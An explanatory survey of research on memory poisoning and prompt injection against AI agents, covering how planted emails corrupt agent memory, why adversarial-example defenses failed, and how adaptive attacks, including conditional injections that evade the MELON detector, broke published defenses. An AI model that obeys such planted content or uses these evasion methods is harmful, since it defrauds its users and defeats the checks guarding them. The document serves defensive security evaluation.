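# Evaluating agent memory defenses against attackers who know the defense

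## What is memory poisoning, and what does it mean to know the defense?

Memory poisoning is an attack on AI agents that keep information from one session to the next. The attacker gets false or malicious content into the agent's memory, and that content affects what the agent does later, sometimes after weeks and in an unrelated conversation. Researchers and companies have proposed various defenses. These are hard to evaluate because a defense can stop every attack on a predetermined list and still fail against an attacker who has studied how it works.

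An agent here is a large language model with access to tools, which are software functions for jobs such as reading email, searching files or making payments. The model on its own carries nothing over between conversations. It can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and each new session starts with a fresh one. Agent memory is information that the agent stores in one session and can retrieve in later ones. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer it, as Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojan Hippo*, a study of attacks on the memory of an email assistant.

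### From an email to a payment

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent with memory works as a repeating cycle. Before a session, the memory system searches its store for items related to the user's request and places them next to it. The agent then does the task, and the system writes a record of the session back into the store, often after summarizing it or merging it with older entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) counts six phases, because stored content can also spread to other agents and may eventually need to be deleted. Three steps are enough to follow a single attack: content enters memory (write), it comes back into the model's context (retrieve), and the agent does something because of it (act).

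In a hypothetical case, the office manager of a small print shop has an AI assistant that reads her email and prepares payments. She asks it to summarize her inbox. One message, supposedly from the shop's paper supplier, says the supplier has changed banks and gives a false account number. The assistant includes the change in its summary, and the memory system saves it when the session closes (write). Five weeks later, the manager asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice. A memory search returns the false account number (retrieve), and the assistant puts it on the payment (act).

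In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) describe a very similar attack in which an email falsely claims that a colleague's address has changed, the agent stores the claim, and a later message goes to the wrong person. Across the agents they tested, planted content entered memory in about 98% of attempts on average and influenced behavior in about 60%. As Piet and colleagues point out, a defense that blocks any one step stops the whole attack.

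How the account number travels from March to April depends on the design of the memory. Piet and colleagues compare four common ones.

The simplest memory design keeps the full conversation history in the context window and drops the oldest text when the window is full. It has no separate store and no search. The supplier's supposed change of bank stays in the window until newer text pushes it out, which may or may not happen within five weeks of heavy use.

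Another design splits past conversations into chunks, each 512 characters long in this study. Software turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each new message, it fetches the eight chunks closest in meaning. A request to pay the paper supplier would probably bring up the chunk about the supplier's bank.

An agent with an explicit list of notes adds to it through a dedicated tool, normally when the user asks it to remember something. The entire list goes into the model's instructions at every turn. The false number gets into the list only if the agent writes it down. After that, it reaches the model without a search, but the manager can open the list and read it.

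In the last design, a second model reads each exchange and extracts short facts from it. Mem0, the open-source system that Piet and colleagues used, retrieves the ten facts nearest to the user's message. The extracting model also removes duplicates and resolves contradictions with stored facts, so in the print shop it might well replace the supplier's true account number with the false one. Lin and colleagues warn that a summarizer authorized to edit the memory can rewrite a user's tentative remark as an apparent fact.

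These differences showed up when Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, poisoned two agent systems that ran on the same model. HERMES automatically loads its saved memory into every new session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. On average, 65% of the malicious entries stored in memory influenced a later session on HERMES, compared with 17% on OpenClaw.

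### Why each session can look clean

Suppose the print shop runs a separate security check on each session. In March, the check covers an ordinary business email, a summary and a new line in memory, but no payment. In April, it covers the manager's own request, a memory about a supplier and a payment to that supplier, but the email is no longer available to check. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the injection looks like a normal write and the exploitation looks like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both.

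The agent may be even easier to fool in the later session. Agents often place retrieved memories in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, and Piet and colleagues observe that training teaches models to trust this part more than the output of tools. A defense that screens incoming email may therefore never screen the same words when they arrive from memory. Microsoft (2026) says in a June post on guarding AI memory that without memory, an attack has to succeed within a single prompt, while with memory, the attacker can stage it over time.

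The attack can still be detected. A rule that compared every payee with a verified list of suppliers would catch the false number in April without any information about what happened in March. Checks that look for signs of an attack in the text of a single session are the weak ones.

### Planted instructions and planted facts

Prompt injection is a related attack that is easily confused with memory poisoning. The attacker hides instructions in content an AI system reads, to make the system act against its user's wishes. Attackers can also use an injection to poison an agent's memory. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an email contains an instruction to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address, disguised as the user's own preference. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the preference and apply it to every later invoice. Dash and colleagues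 distinguish the attacks by the effort they take, since a prompt injection has to be in the context each time it is to work, whereas memory poisoning needs one successful write.

But a poisoned memory can be a false statement with no instruction in it. The email to the print shop states something false, and the assistant sends money to the wrong account while doing what the manager asked. Dash and colleagues separate "strong-signal" attacks, which have recognizable wording such as a command to remember something, from "weak-signal" attacks, which read like legitimate content. All four prompt-injection detectors they tested did worse on the weak-signal attacks. PromptArmor, which had the best overall balance, caught 84% of the strong-signal attacks and 43% of the weak-signal ones. Planted facts are not always the attacker's better choice, though. OpenClaw, which saves little to memory, stored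 fabricated facts in only 8% of trials, compared with 65% for HERMES.

Planted instructions are already in circulation. In a February post on what it calls AI recommendation poisoning, Microsoft (2026) reported that over 60 days its researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in links from email traffic. Many of the links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, and the prompts were instructions for the reader's assistant to remember the company as, for instance, a trusted source. These are counts of attempts, whose effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

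In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) placed malicious records directly into the memories or knowledge bases of three kinds of agent. They reported an average attack success rate above 80% with fewer than 0.1% of the entries poisoned. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that needs only ordinary queries to an agent whose users share one memory. It succeeded 76.8% of the time on average.

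Such figures depend heavily on the set-up. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated MINJA on a health-records agent using GPT-4o-mini and got a success rate of 62% when the memory started empty. The rate fell to about 7% when the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the patient in question. The experiment used a single pair of patients, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but an empty memory clearly favors the attacker.

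### Families of defense

Defenses differ mostly in where they intervene. Content filters remove text that looks malicious. Microsoft's classifiers do this before Microsoft 365 Copilot saves a memory, and the auditor model used as a baseline in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) does it after retrieval. Warnings keep the text but add a label, for example to show the model that a memory came from an outside email. Cross-checks compare memories with one another. A-MemGuard, for example, has the model reason from each retrieved memory separately and discards those that lead it away from the consensus. Limits on tools restrict what the agent can do regardless of what its memory contains, for instance by switching off outgoing email in certain sessions.

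A provenance gate is a check outside the model that allows or blocks an action based on the provenance of the memories behind it, meaning where they came from and what contributed to them. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) tests warnings and gates as separate conditions because a model can ignore a warning but cannot override a gate it does not control.

In the print shop, a filter would have to recognize one account number as suspicious in an otherwise ordinary email, while a gate would only need to detect that the number came from outside. But as *Utility Under Attack* (2026) stresses, a trust label describes the channel on which a memory arrived, not whether the memory is true. If the real supplier announced a real change of bank, that message would get the same label as the fake.

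### Static attacks, adaptive attacks and how to count success

A static attack is one that testers fix in advance and do not change to suit the defense. An adaptive attack is one that they design or optimize against that defense. Suppose the print shop's filter deletes sentences that give the assistant commands. A static test might send it a thousand emails full of commands, and the filter might stop every one. An adaptive tester would first find out what the filter deletes, then try an email that states a falsehood but gives no commands. Stopping the thousand emails would not show whether the filter can stop this one.

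*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls evaluation against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". The paper is about inputs that trick machine-learning systems into errors, such as subtly altered images, but the same reasoning applies to memory defenses. Existing attacks were tuned against earlier defenses, so they may fail against a new one for reasons that have little to do with its strength. Using a lot of computing power does not by itself make an attack adaptive. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) objects to tests of language-model defenses that run a generic optimization program without adjusting it to the defense being tested.

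The usual measure in all these tests is the attack success rate, the share of attack trials in which the attacker's goal is reached. If 40 trials out of 50 succeed, the rate is 80%. With memory poisoning, one has to ask which goal the testers counted, because the full attack is a product of its steps:

P(attack succeeds) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the malicious content is in memory, and they separately measure how often stored entries have an effect later. On OpenClaw, conditional attacks, which wait for a common user reply such as "yes", entered memory in 68% of trials, compared with only 18% for a plain command to remember something. But 14% of the stored entries from the conditional attacks had an effect later, against 44% for the plain command. Multiplying the two rates gives about the same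 overall success for both, roughly 9% for the conditional attacks and 8% for the plain command.

The same question applies to *AgentPoison*. Alongside the headline rate of over 80%, Chen and colleagues report that their attack retrieved the poisoned records 82% of the time and succeeded end to end 63% of the time. Yang and colleagues point out that the standard rate covers only the session in which the injection happens. They add the measure that matters for the print shop, behavioral reach, which is the share of runs in which the attacker achieves their objective in at least one later session.

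### What the attacker knows and what stays secret

The idea of testing a defense against someone who knows it comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should remain secure even if its design fell into enemy hands. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Only the key, the short secret value that locks and unlocks a particular message, has to stay secret. Many people have to know a design, and replacing it after a leak is slow and expensive, while a key's owner can change it quickly.

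Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine-learning defenses. Testers should assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works, though the defender may keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker who can query the system cannot extract it. Random numbers drawn anew for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed set of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

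For an agent's memory, knowing the defense means knowing which filter is running, how the warnings are worded and what rules a gate applies, but not having the office manager's password. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes a gate that assigns content an origin based on the channel it arrives on, such as authenticated user input or a tool on an approved list, ideally one with cryptographic authentication. An attacker can know this rule and still be unable to log in as the manager or sign a message with the tool's key.

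Studies differ in how much their attackers know. Piet and colleagues assume the attacker knows the system prompt, the memory design and the tools, but not the model's internal parameters, reasoning that anyone can build a similar agent and probe it. Dash and colleagues assume an outsider who does not know which model is in use. A better-informed attacker could do at least as well as this outsider, so Dash and colleagues' success rates are best read as a lower bound.

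Some secrets pass only one of the two tests. For example, a developer might keep private the score above which a filter blocks an email. This threshold is easy to replace, but an attacker who can send many emails and see which ones get through can work out roughly where it lies. A tester should therefore assume that the attacker knows it.

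## Why did so many defenses against adversarial examples fail?

Research on image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into categories such as cat or truck, showed how misleading a weak test can be. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier put it in the wrong category. Many teams published defenses that had done well in their tests. Between 2017 and 2020, three studies tested 32 of these defenses with attacks designed against them, and the attacks got past 30 at least in part.

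Attackers usually find adversarial examples by following a gradient. A classifier's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is for a given picture. The gradient of the loss shows, for every pixel, which way to nudge it to make the answer a little more wrong. The attacker nudges all the pixels, computes the gradient again for the new picture and repeats this, often hundreds of times. One step of the most common version, projected gradient descent, is

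new x = Clip(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)))

where x is the current picture, y its correct label, L the loss, ∇L the gradient and α the size of the nudge. Clip moves any pixel that has strayed too far back to the permitted distance from the original. A typical limit is 8 steps on the 255-step scale of each color value. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog, and the answer "dog" would be correct.

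A defense's usual score is its accuracy under attack, the share of test pictures the classifier still labels correctly. Any mistake in running the attack raises this score, so developers who test their own defense get a better result when they attack it badly.

### Detectors that faced only weak attacks

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. A detector tries to recognize and reject altered pictures, much as a filter on an agent's memory tries to reject malicious emails. Six did significantly worse than their developers believed, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector. None withstood an attacker who knew everything about the detector. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple sets of pictures.

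The original tests had mostly used quick, weak attacks. One detector, which examined the inner layers of the classifier, caught 99% of the pictures those attacks produced. Carlini and Wagner then used a stronger attack that still took no account of the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of the pictures from this attack, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. When they adapted the attack to the detector, the detector failed completely.

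Some developers had also tested their defenses on a set of pictures that was too easy. One detector looked for a statistical pattern that appeared to separate altered pictures of handwritten digits from unaltered ones. The pattern arose because the borders of digit pictures are nearly always blank, and the usual attacks left faint marks there. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories.

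The most resistant detector classified each picture many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and rejected pictures whose answers varied too much. Against Carlini and Wagner's first adapted attack, it still caught 60% of the altered pictures. The researchers then worked out that they had expressed the attacker's goal in a form their search handled badly, rewrote it, and succeeded 98% of the time. The detector did force the changes to CIFAR-10 pictures to be about five times larger, but they were still invisible. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after one attempt, they could have reported that the defense survived an adaptive attack.

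### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018, developers routinely tested against the stronger, many-step attacks, and some defenses appeared to resist them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defenses accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine reported robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues got past six of those completely and one partially.

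A defense obfuscates gradients when it makes them useless to the attacker's search. For example, a defense might round every color value to one of a few levels before the classifier gets the picture. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. Altered pictures that fool the classifier still exist, but the attacker can no longer find them in the usual way.

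Athalye and colleagues got around defenses that round pixel values by keeping the rounding when they classified the picture but ignoring it when they computed how to change the pixels. Because a rounded picture is close to the original, the approximate direction was good enough over many steps.

Randomness can hide the gradient too. One defense resized each picture by a random amount and added random padding, so the gradient differed on every run. Its developers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. In other defenses, the picture passes through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. An approximation worked there as well, cutting the accuracy of PixelDefend, which "purifies" pictures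 before classification, from a reported 46% to 9%.

The original tests missed all this because the developers treated a failed search for adversarial examples as evidence that their defense was strong, even though some had designed their own attacks. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each color value into a string of ones and zeros. Its developers designed an attack that searched for such strings, and it left accuracy at 50%. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 1% while allowing only half as much change to the pixels.

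### Adaptive tests that fell short

According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of new defenses that developers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from near zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The paper circumvented all thirteen defenses it examined from leading conferences, although developers had tested almost all of them with adaptive attacks.

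Here, "circumvented" means that accuracy fell well below the published figure. In most cases it fell to the level of a comparable classifier with no defense, although a few of the thirteen defenses retained some robustness. The developers of twelve of the defenses replied and confirmed the results.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Some developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Others had stopped their attacks too soon. For example, one defense combined several networks trained to disagree with one another, and its developers reported 48% accuracy after attacks of ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 26% with larger steps alone, then to 10% with 250 steps, to 7% with three attempts per picture, and to zero with a different kind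 of attack on the remaining pictures.

Some evaluations also used overcomplicated attacks. The developers of one detector tested it using a search with four simultaneous goals, which made it hard to tell whether the search was working properly on any of them. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an image that fooled the classifier with high confidence, then moved it gradually back toward the original until the detector accepted it. This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

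The most instructive of the thirteen defenses is probably one whose developers seemed to Tramèr and colleagues to have done everything right. It trained a separate detector for each category, and a picture had to pass only the detector for the category the classifier predicted. The developers' attack tried to pass whichever wrong category's detector was easiest, which wasted part of the permitted change to the picture. An attack that aimed at one category at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

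### Signs that a test is too weak

Many of these mistakes are visible in the published numbers. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs in 2018. Carlini and colleagues included them in their 2019 guide to evaluating defenses, a checklist that was based on earlier failures and tested no new defenses. Most of the signs follow from the rule that giving the attacker more knowledge, more attempts or more freedom should never make the attack less successful.

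If an attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access, the full-access attack is flawed. Thermometer encoding showed this sign before anyone broke it. When its developers combined it with another defense, accuracy was 80% under their full-access attack but only 67% under an attack prepared on a different model.

Likewise, an attack tailored to the defense should do much better than one that ignores it. Mixup Inference is a defense that blends each picture with random others. Tailoring the attack to it lowered accuracy only from 63% to about 57%. A better-designed attack lowered it to 44%, close to the same network's accuracy under attack with no defense.

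An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed. The developers of a defense based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at a limit so loose that an attacker could turn every image the same plain gray. A classifier can only guess on such images, which gives 10% accuracy with ten categories. A numerically unstable step in the code was spoiling the gradients, though the developers had taken their graph as evidence that the gradients were sound. When Tramèr and colleagues removed that step, accuracy under an ordinary limit fell from 57% to less than 5%.

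An evaluation is also suspect if a single-step attack beats a many-step one, random guessing finds adversarial pictures that a gradient search misses, or allowing larger changes to the picture lowers the success rate. If doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate, the attack was stopped too early.

Carlini and colleagues also ask testers to count results picture by picture. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on pictures 1 to 40 out of 100, and another on pictures 41 to 80. Each attack alone has a 40% success rate, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 80% of the pictures.

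A defense that shows none of these signs may still fail. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and they expect some useless defenses to pass it. They also point out that random testing is poor at finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker looks for it on purpose.

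### What held up

The two defenses in the 2018 study whose published results stood were both forms of adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on attacked pictures until it labels them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as a contest with two sides. For each training picture, a search looks for the permitted change δ that does the most damage, and training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce that damage:

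choose θ to minimize the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The search for adversarial examples runs again as the network changes, so the attack keeps adapting during training. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, a network trained this way kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 color steps. Most of the other defenses in the study scored below 10% when used alone.

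Adversarial training depends on having a good attack to train with, so defenses that make gradients less useful also make the training less effective. One of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to make gradients useless. Its reported accuracy with adversarial training was 50%, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16%. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 30% accuracy under attack, worse than adversarial training alone.

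Training a network against one kind of change, such as small changes to every pixel, also gives it only limited robustness to other kinds, and may make it less accurate on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust classifiers with ordinary ones and found that the newest robust classifiers are closer to ordinary accuracy than the early ones were, but that a substantial gap remains, especially on harder sets of pictures.

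Perfect accuracy under attack may not be the right target. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes research in which accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% as models and training data grow, partly because some of the altered pictures fool people too.

A better attack could still lower any of these scores. A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer, so better attacks cannot lower its certified score. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the classifier's most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, a small change to the picture cannot overturn it.

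On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they certified 49% accuracy for changes with a total size below 0.5. A change of size 0.5 is roughly equivalent to changing one color value of one pixel by half its range, or making a far fainter change across the whole picture. The guarantee is also narrow because, as Carlini and colleagues note, such proofs generally apply only to the specific pictures tested, not to new ones.

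### What standard attack suites could fix

Many errors in these studies came from developers choosing and tuning their own attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of different attacks with no settings for the developer to choose. *RobustBench* (2020) used AutoAttack to create a public ranking of defended classifiers. These tools made results comparable and left developers fewer ways to run an attack badly by accident.

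AutoAttack computes new images for each classifier, but it follows the same procedure against every defense, which makes it a static test in the sense used here. It covered four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and it only partially succeeded against two that they broke completely. It also cannot be applied directly to many other kinds of defense, including detectors. More generally, Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops that particular attack. A good score on a standard suite is therefore a reason to begin adaptive testing.

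Their claim that people would always have to design adaptive attacks by hand is less certain now. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to break published defenses without help. One agent broke 75% of the defenses written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, and an agent using a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These results are from March 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then.

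### From pictures to language agents

The rule about giving the attacker more also applies to a memory defense. If someone who has studied the print shop's filter gets fewer false emails into memory than someone using a stock list, the testers should suspect that their adapted attack is weak before they credit the filter. Other parts of the image work are harder to transfer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that security problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problem, which is still unsolved.

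Researchers could agree on how much an attacker may change a picture. Text has no such limit, because anyone who emails the print shop can write whatever they want without staying close to an original email. Two teams testing the same filter may therefore allow very different attacks and get results that can't be compared.

The check with an unlimited attacker also becomes less useful. An attacker who can change a picture without limit will always succeed, because they can replace it with a different picture. But an attacker who can write any email may still be unable to trigger a payment, for instance because the assistant has no access to the bank account. In that case, a success rate below 100% doesn't indicate a faulty test.

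Success can be hard to define. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but many studies of language models use another model to judge whether an output is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that this judge can be wrong, and that a defense whose filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same cases.

They accept that prompt injection often has a clearer goal, such as sending an unauthorized email. A payment to the wrong account is just as easy to count. It is harder to tell whether a stored instruction to treat a company as a trusted source has worked, since the assistant might have recommended that company anyway.

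Measuring how much a defense reduces usefulness is also harder for agents. An image defense has to preserve accuracy on one task, while an agent's users may ask for almost anything. Usefulness has to be measured along with safety, because an agent that refuses every request is safe but useless.

Automated search is also less reliable for text than for images. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by a similarly small amount, so gradients guide the search much less well. Rando and colleagues report that optimization methods tend to produce gibberish and that people still find stronger attacks by hand, whereas for images automated search finds the stronger attacks. A memory filter that rejected only such gibberish would, much like an obfuscated gradient, block the search without fixing the weakness. Nasr and colleagues accordingly used human attackers as well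 as several kinds of automated search when they tested twelve language-model defenses in 2025.

Many of the most widely used models are also closed, and their developers update them without notice. A tester who repeats an experiment a few months later may be attacking a different model, and cannot tell whether a lower attack success rate comes from the memory defense or the new model.

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the work was bound to get messier as the field moved from toy problems to real attackers. Another objection they discuss is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. Rando and colleagues grant that this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the strongest ones. For research aimed at scientific understanding, they recommend narrow problems where success is formally defined, as it once was for images by a limit on pixel changes.

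## What happened when prompt-injection defenses met attacks designed against them?

Defenses for language models have fared much like defenses for image classifiers. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, described attacks on twelve published defenses. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the defenses' developers had reported rates near zero. The paper appeared in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading security conference.

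### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

The twelve defenses belong to four families. Prompting defenses change the text around untrusted content. Spotlighting, for example, marks the content with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Training defenses use examples of attacks to teach the model to resist them. Filters are separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel, for instance, asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of an injection.

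Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker access. An attacker with full access can inspect the model's parameters and compute gradients. One with less access sees the model's outputs and the probabilities behind them, and the most restricted attacker sees only the outputs. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power at every level because they wanted to know whether a defense could be beaten at all.

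All their attacks repeat a loop of proposing text, scoring how well it works, and using the best attempts to write new ones. They used gradients, which are unreliable for text, against only one defense. They also used reinforcement learning, which trains a language model by trial and error to write attacks, and evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts. They also held an online competition with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

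They tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which an agent reads emails, files or web pages that contain an attacker's text. In the table, the static attack is the fixed injection that comes with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack is the evolutionary search.

| Defense | How it works | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks untrusted content | as low as 1% | above 95% |
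| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | compares two runs of the agent | 23% | 76% without knowledge of the defense, 95% with it |

The filters' figures are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON's are for Llama 3.3 70B. The other four defenses did no better. Attacks worked every time against StruQ, Circuit Breakers and Data Sentinel, and 98% of the time against RPO, a prompting defense against jailbreaks.

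A low success rate for static attacks can come from the model rather than the defense. GPT-5 Mini resisted all of AgentDojo's static attacks with no defense added, so even a useless defense would have scored perfectly. The search succeeded against undefended GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time. Adding Spotlighting or PIGuard reduced this to just under 50%, so they may offer some protection, although Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search to overcome it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks succeeded 30% of the time with no defense and 28% with Model Armor, so the filter did little even against well-known attacks.

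### What knowing the defense was worth

MELON runs the agent once normally, then again with the same retrieved content but with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarize that content. If the agent attempts the same action in both runs, the user's request can't be the cause, so MELON flags the content as an injection. In the print shop, this would catch an email that made the assistant attempt a payment when its only job was to summarize.

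An injection gets past MELON if it works in the real run and does nothing in the second run. When Nasr and colleagues ran their search without telling the attacking model about the defense, the attack succeeded 76% of the time, because some of the injections it tried happened to behave this way. When they gave the model full knowledge of MELON, it quickly found injections that take effect only under certain conditions, and the success rate rose to 95%.

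Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the defense and 95% of the time when it did, so keeping MELON secret would have protected its users very little. Even the uninformed attacker could adapt to the defense, because every attempt ran against an agent with MELON switched on and the search kept what worked. Since anyone can read how MELON works, 95% is the more relevant figure.

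When the search attacked filters, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker may not see. Someone emailing the print shop would learn at most whether the money arrived. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker only a count of successes and did not reveal which defense was running. After six rounds of revision, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to 28% on GPT-4o-mini, but only to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The earlier study used different models, so feedback may not explain the whole gap between these rates and 71%.

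### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared human participants with the evolutionary search on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the participants collectively succeeded in all 29. These figures are not directly comparable, because the search had one run of up to 800 queries per scenario, while the human figure counts a scenario as beaten if any one of up to several hundred people succeeded.

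Comparing the search with individual participants is fairer. Of the three who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. Extra runs would probably help the search as well. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one of three runs would succeed 97% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others.

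Most individual submissions failed. In the MELON challenge, no more than 2.4% succeeded on any model. Success rates per submission are a poor way to rank defenses. With PromptGuard in place, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how often they tried. The participants did not know that a defense might be running. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers details of the defense.

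Larger contests have also found that few attacks succeed but that no model resisted every attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models. Over 60,000 of them, or about 3%, succeeded. Dziemian (2026) reports on a later contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people attacked 13 models and succeeded against every one.

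The choice of automated attack matters more when testers can't recruit hundreds of people. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that a search using only the model's responses succeeded 45% of the time against a small open model, while a gradient attack with full access to the model succeeded 24% of the time. Against GPT-5, the search succeeded in about 5% of attempts, but in 30% of cases it succeeded at least once in four attempts.

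### Adaptation or persistence?

An attacker who gets many attempts will sometimes succeed just by trying repeatedly, so a high success rate for adaptive attacks does not by itself show that adapting to the defense helped.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, measured how much two defenses weakened when attacks were adapted to them. With a filter that rejects text resembling gibberish, an attack optimized against an undefended agent succeeded 22% of the time, and one optimized with the filter in mind succeeded 61% of the time. With a defense that paraphrases incoming text, the rates were 8% and 54%.

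The study tested eight defenses, and its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each one. A detector that had caught 61% of the original attacks caught 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defense, both agents ran on small open models, and there were only 100 test cases. The study did not test combinations of defenses or measure their effect on ordinary tasks.

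*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) studied how attackers learn from one attempt to the next. Language models attacked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 21 scenarios, such as getting a model to reveal a password or accept a forged review score. The target model started afresh in every round, while the attacker kept a record of its earlier attempts and the replies. In the first round, the attackers succeeded in 0% of battles against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By the fifteenth, they had succeeded in 7.9% of battles against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising.

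On three of the scenarios, an attacker that could see its own history won 13 of 36 battles. An attacker that also had fifteen attempts but no history won none, so the number of attempts does not explain the increase.

Jain and colleagues also saved successful attack sequences and replayed them. The replays worked 67% of the time on the model they came from but only 12% on the other two, so a collection of old attacks is a poor test of a new model.

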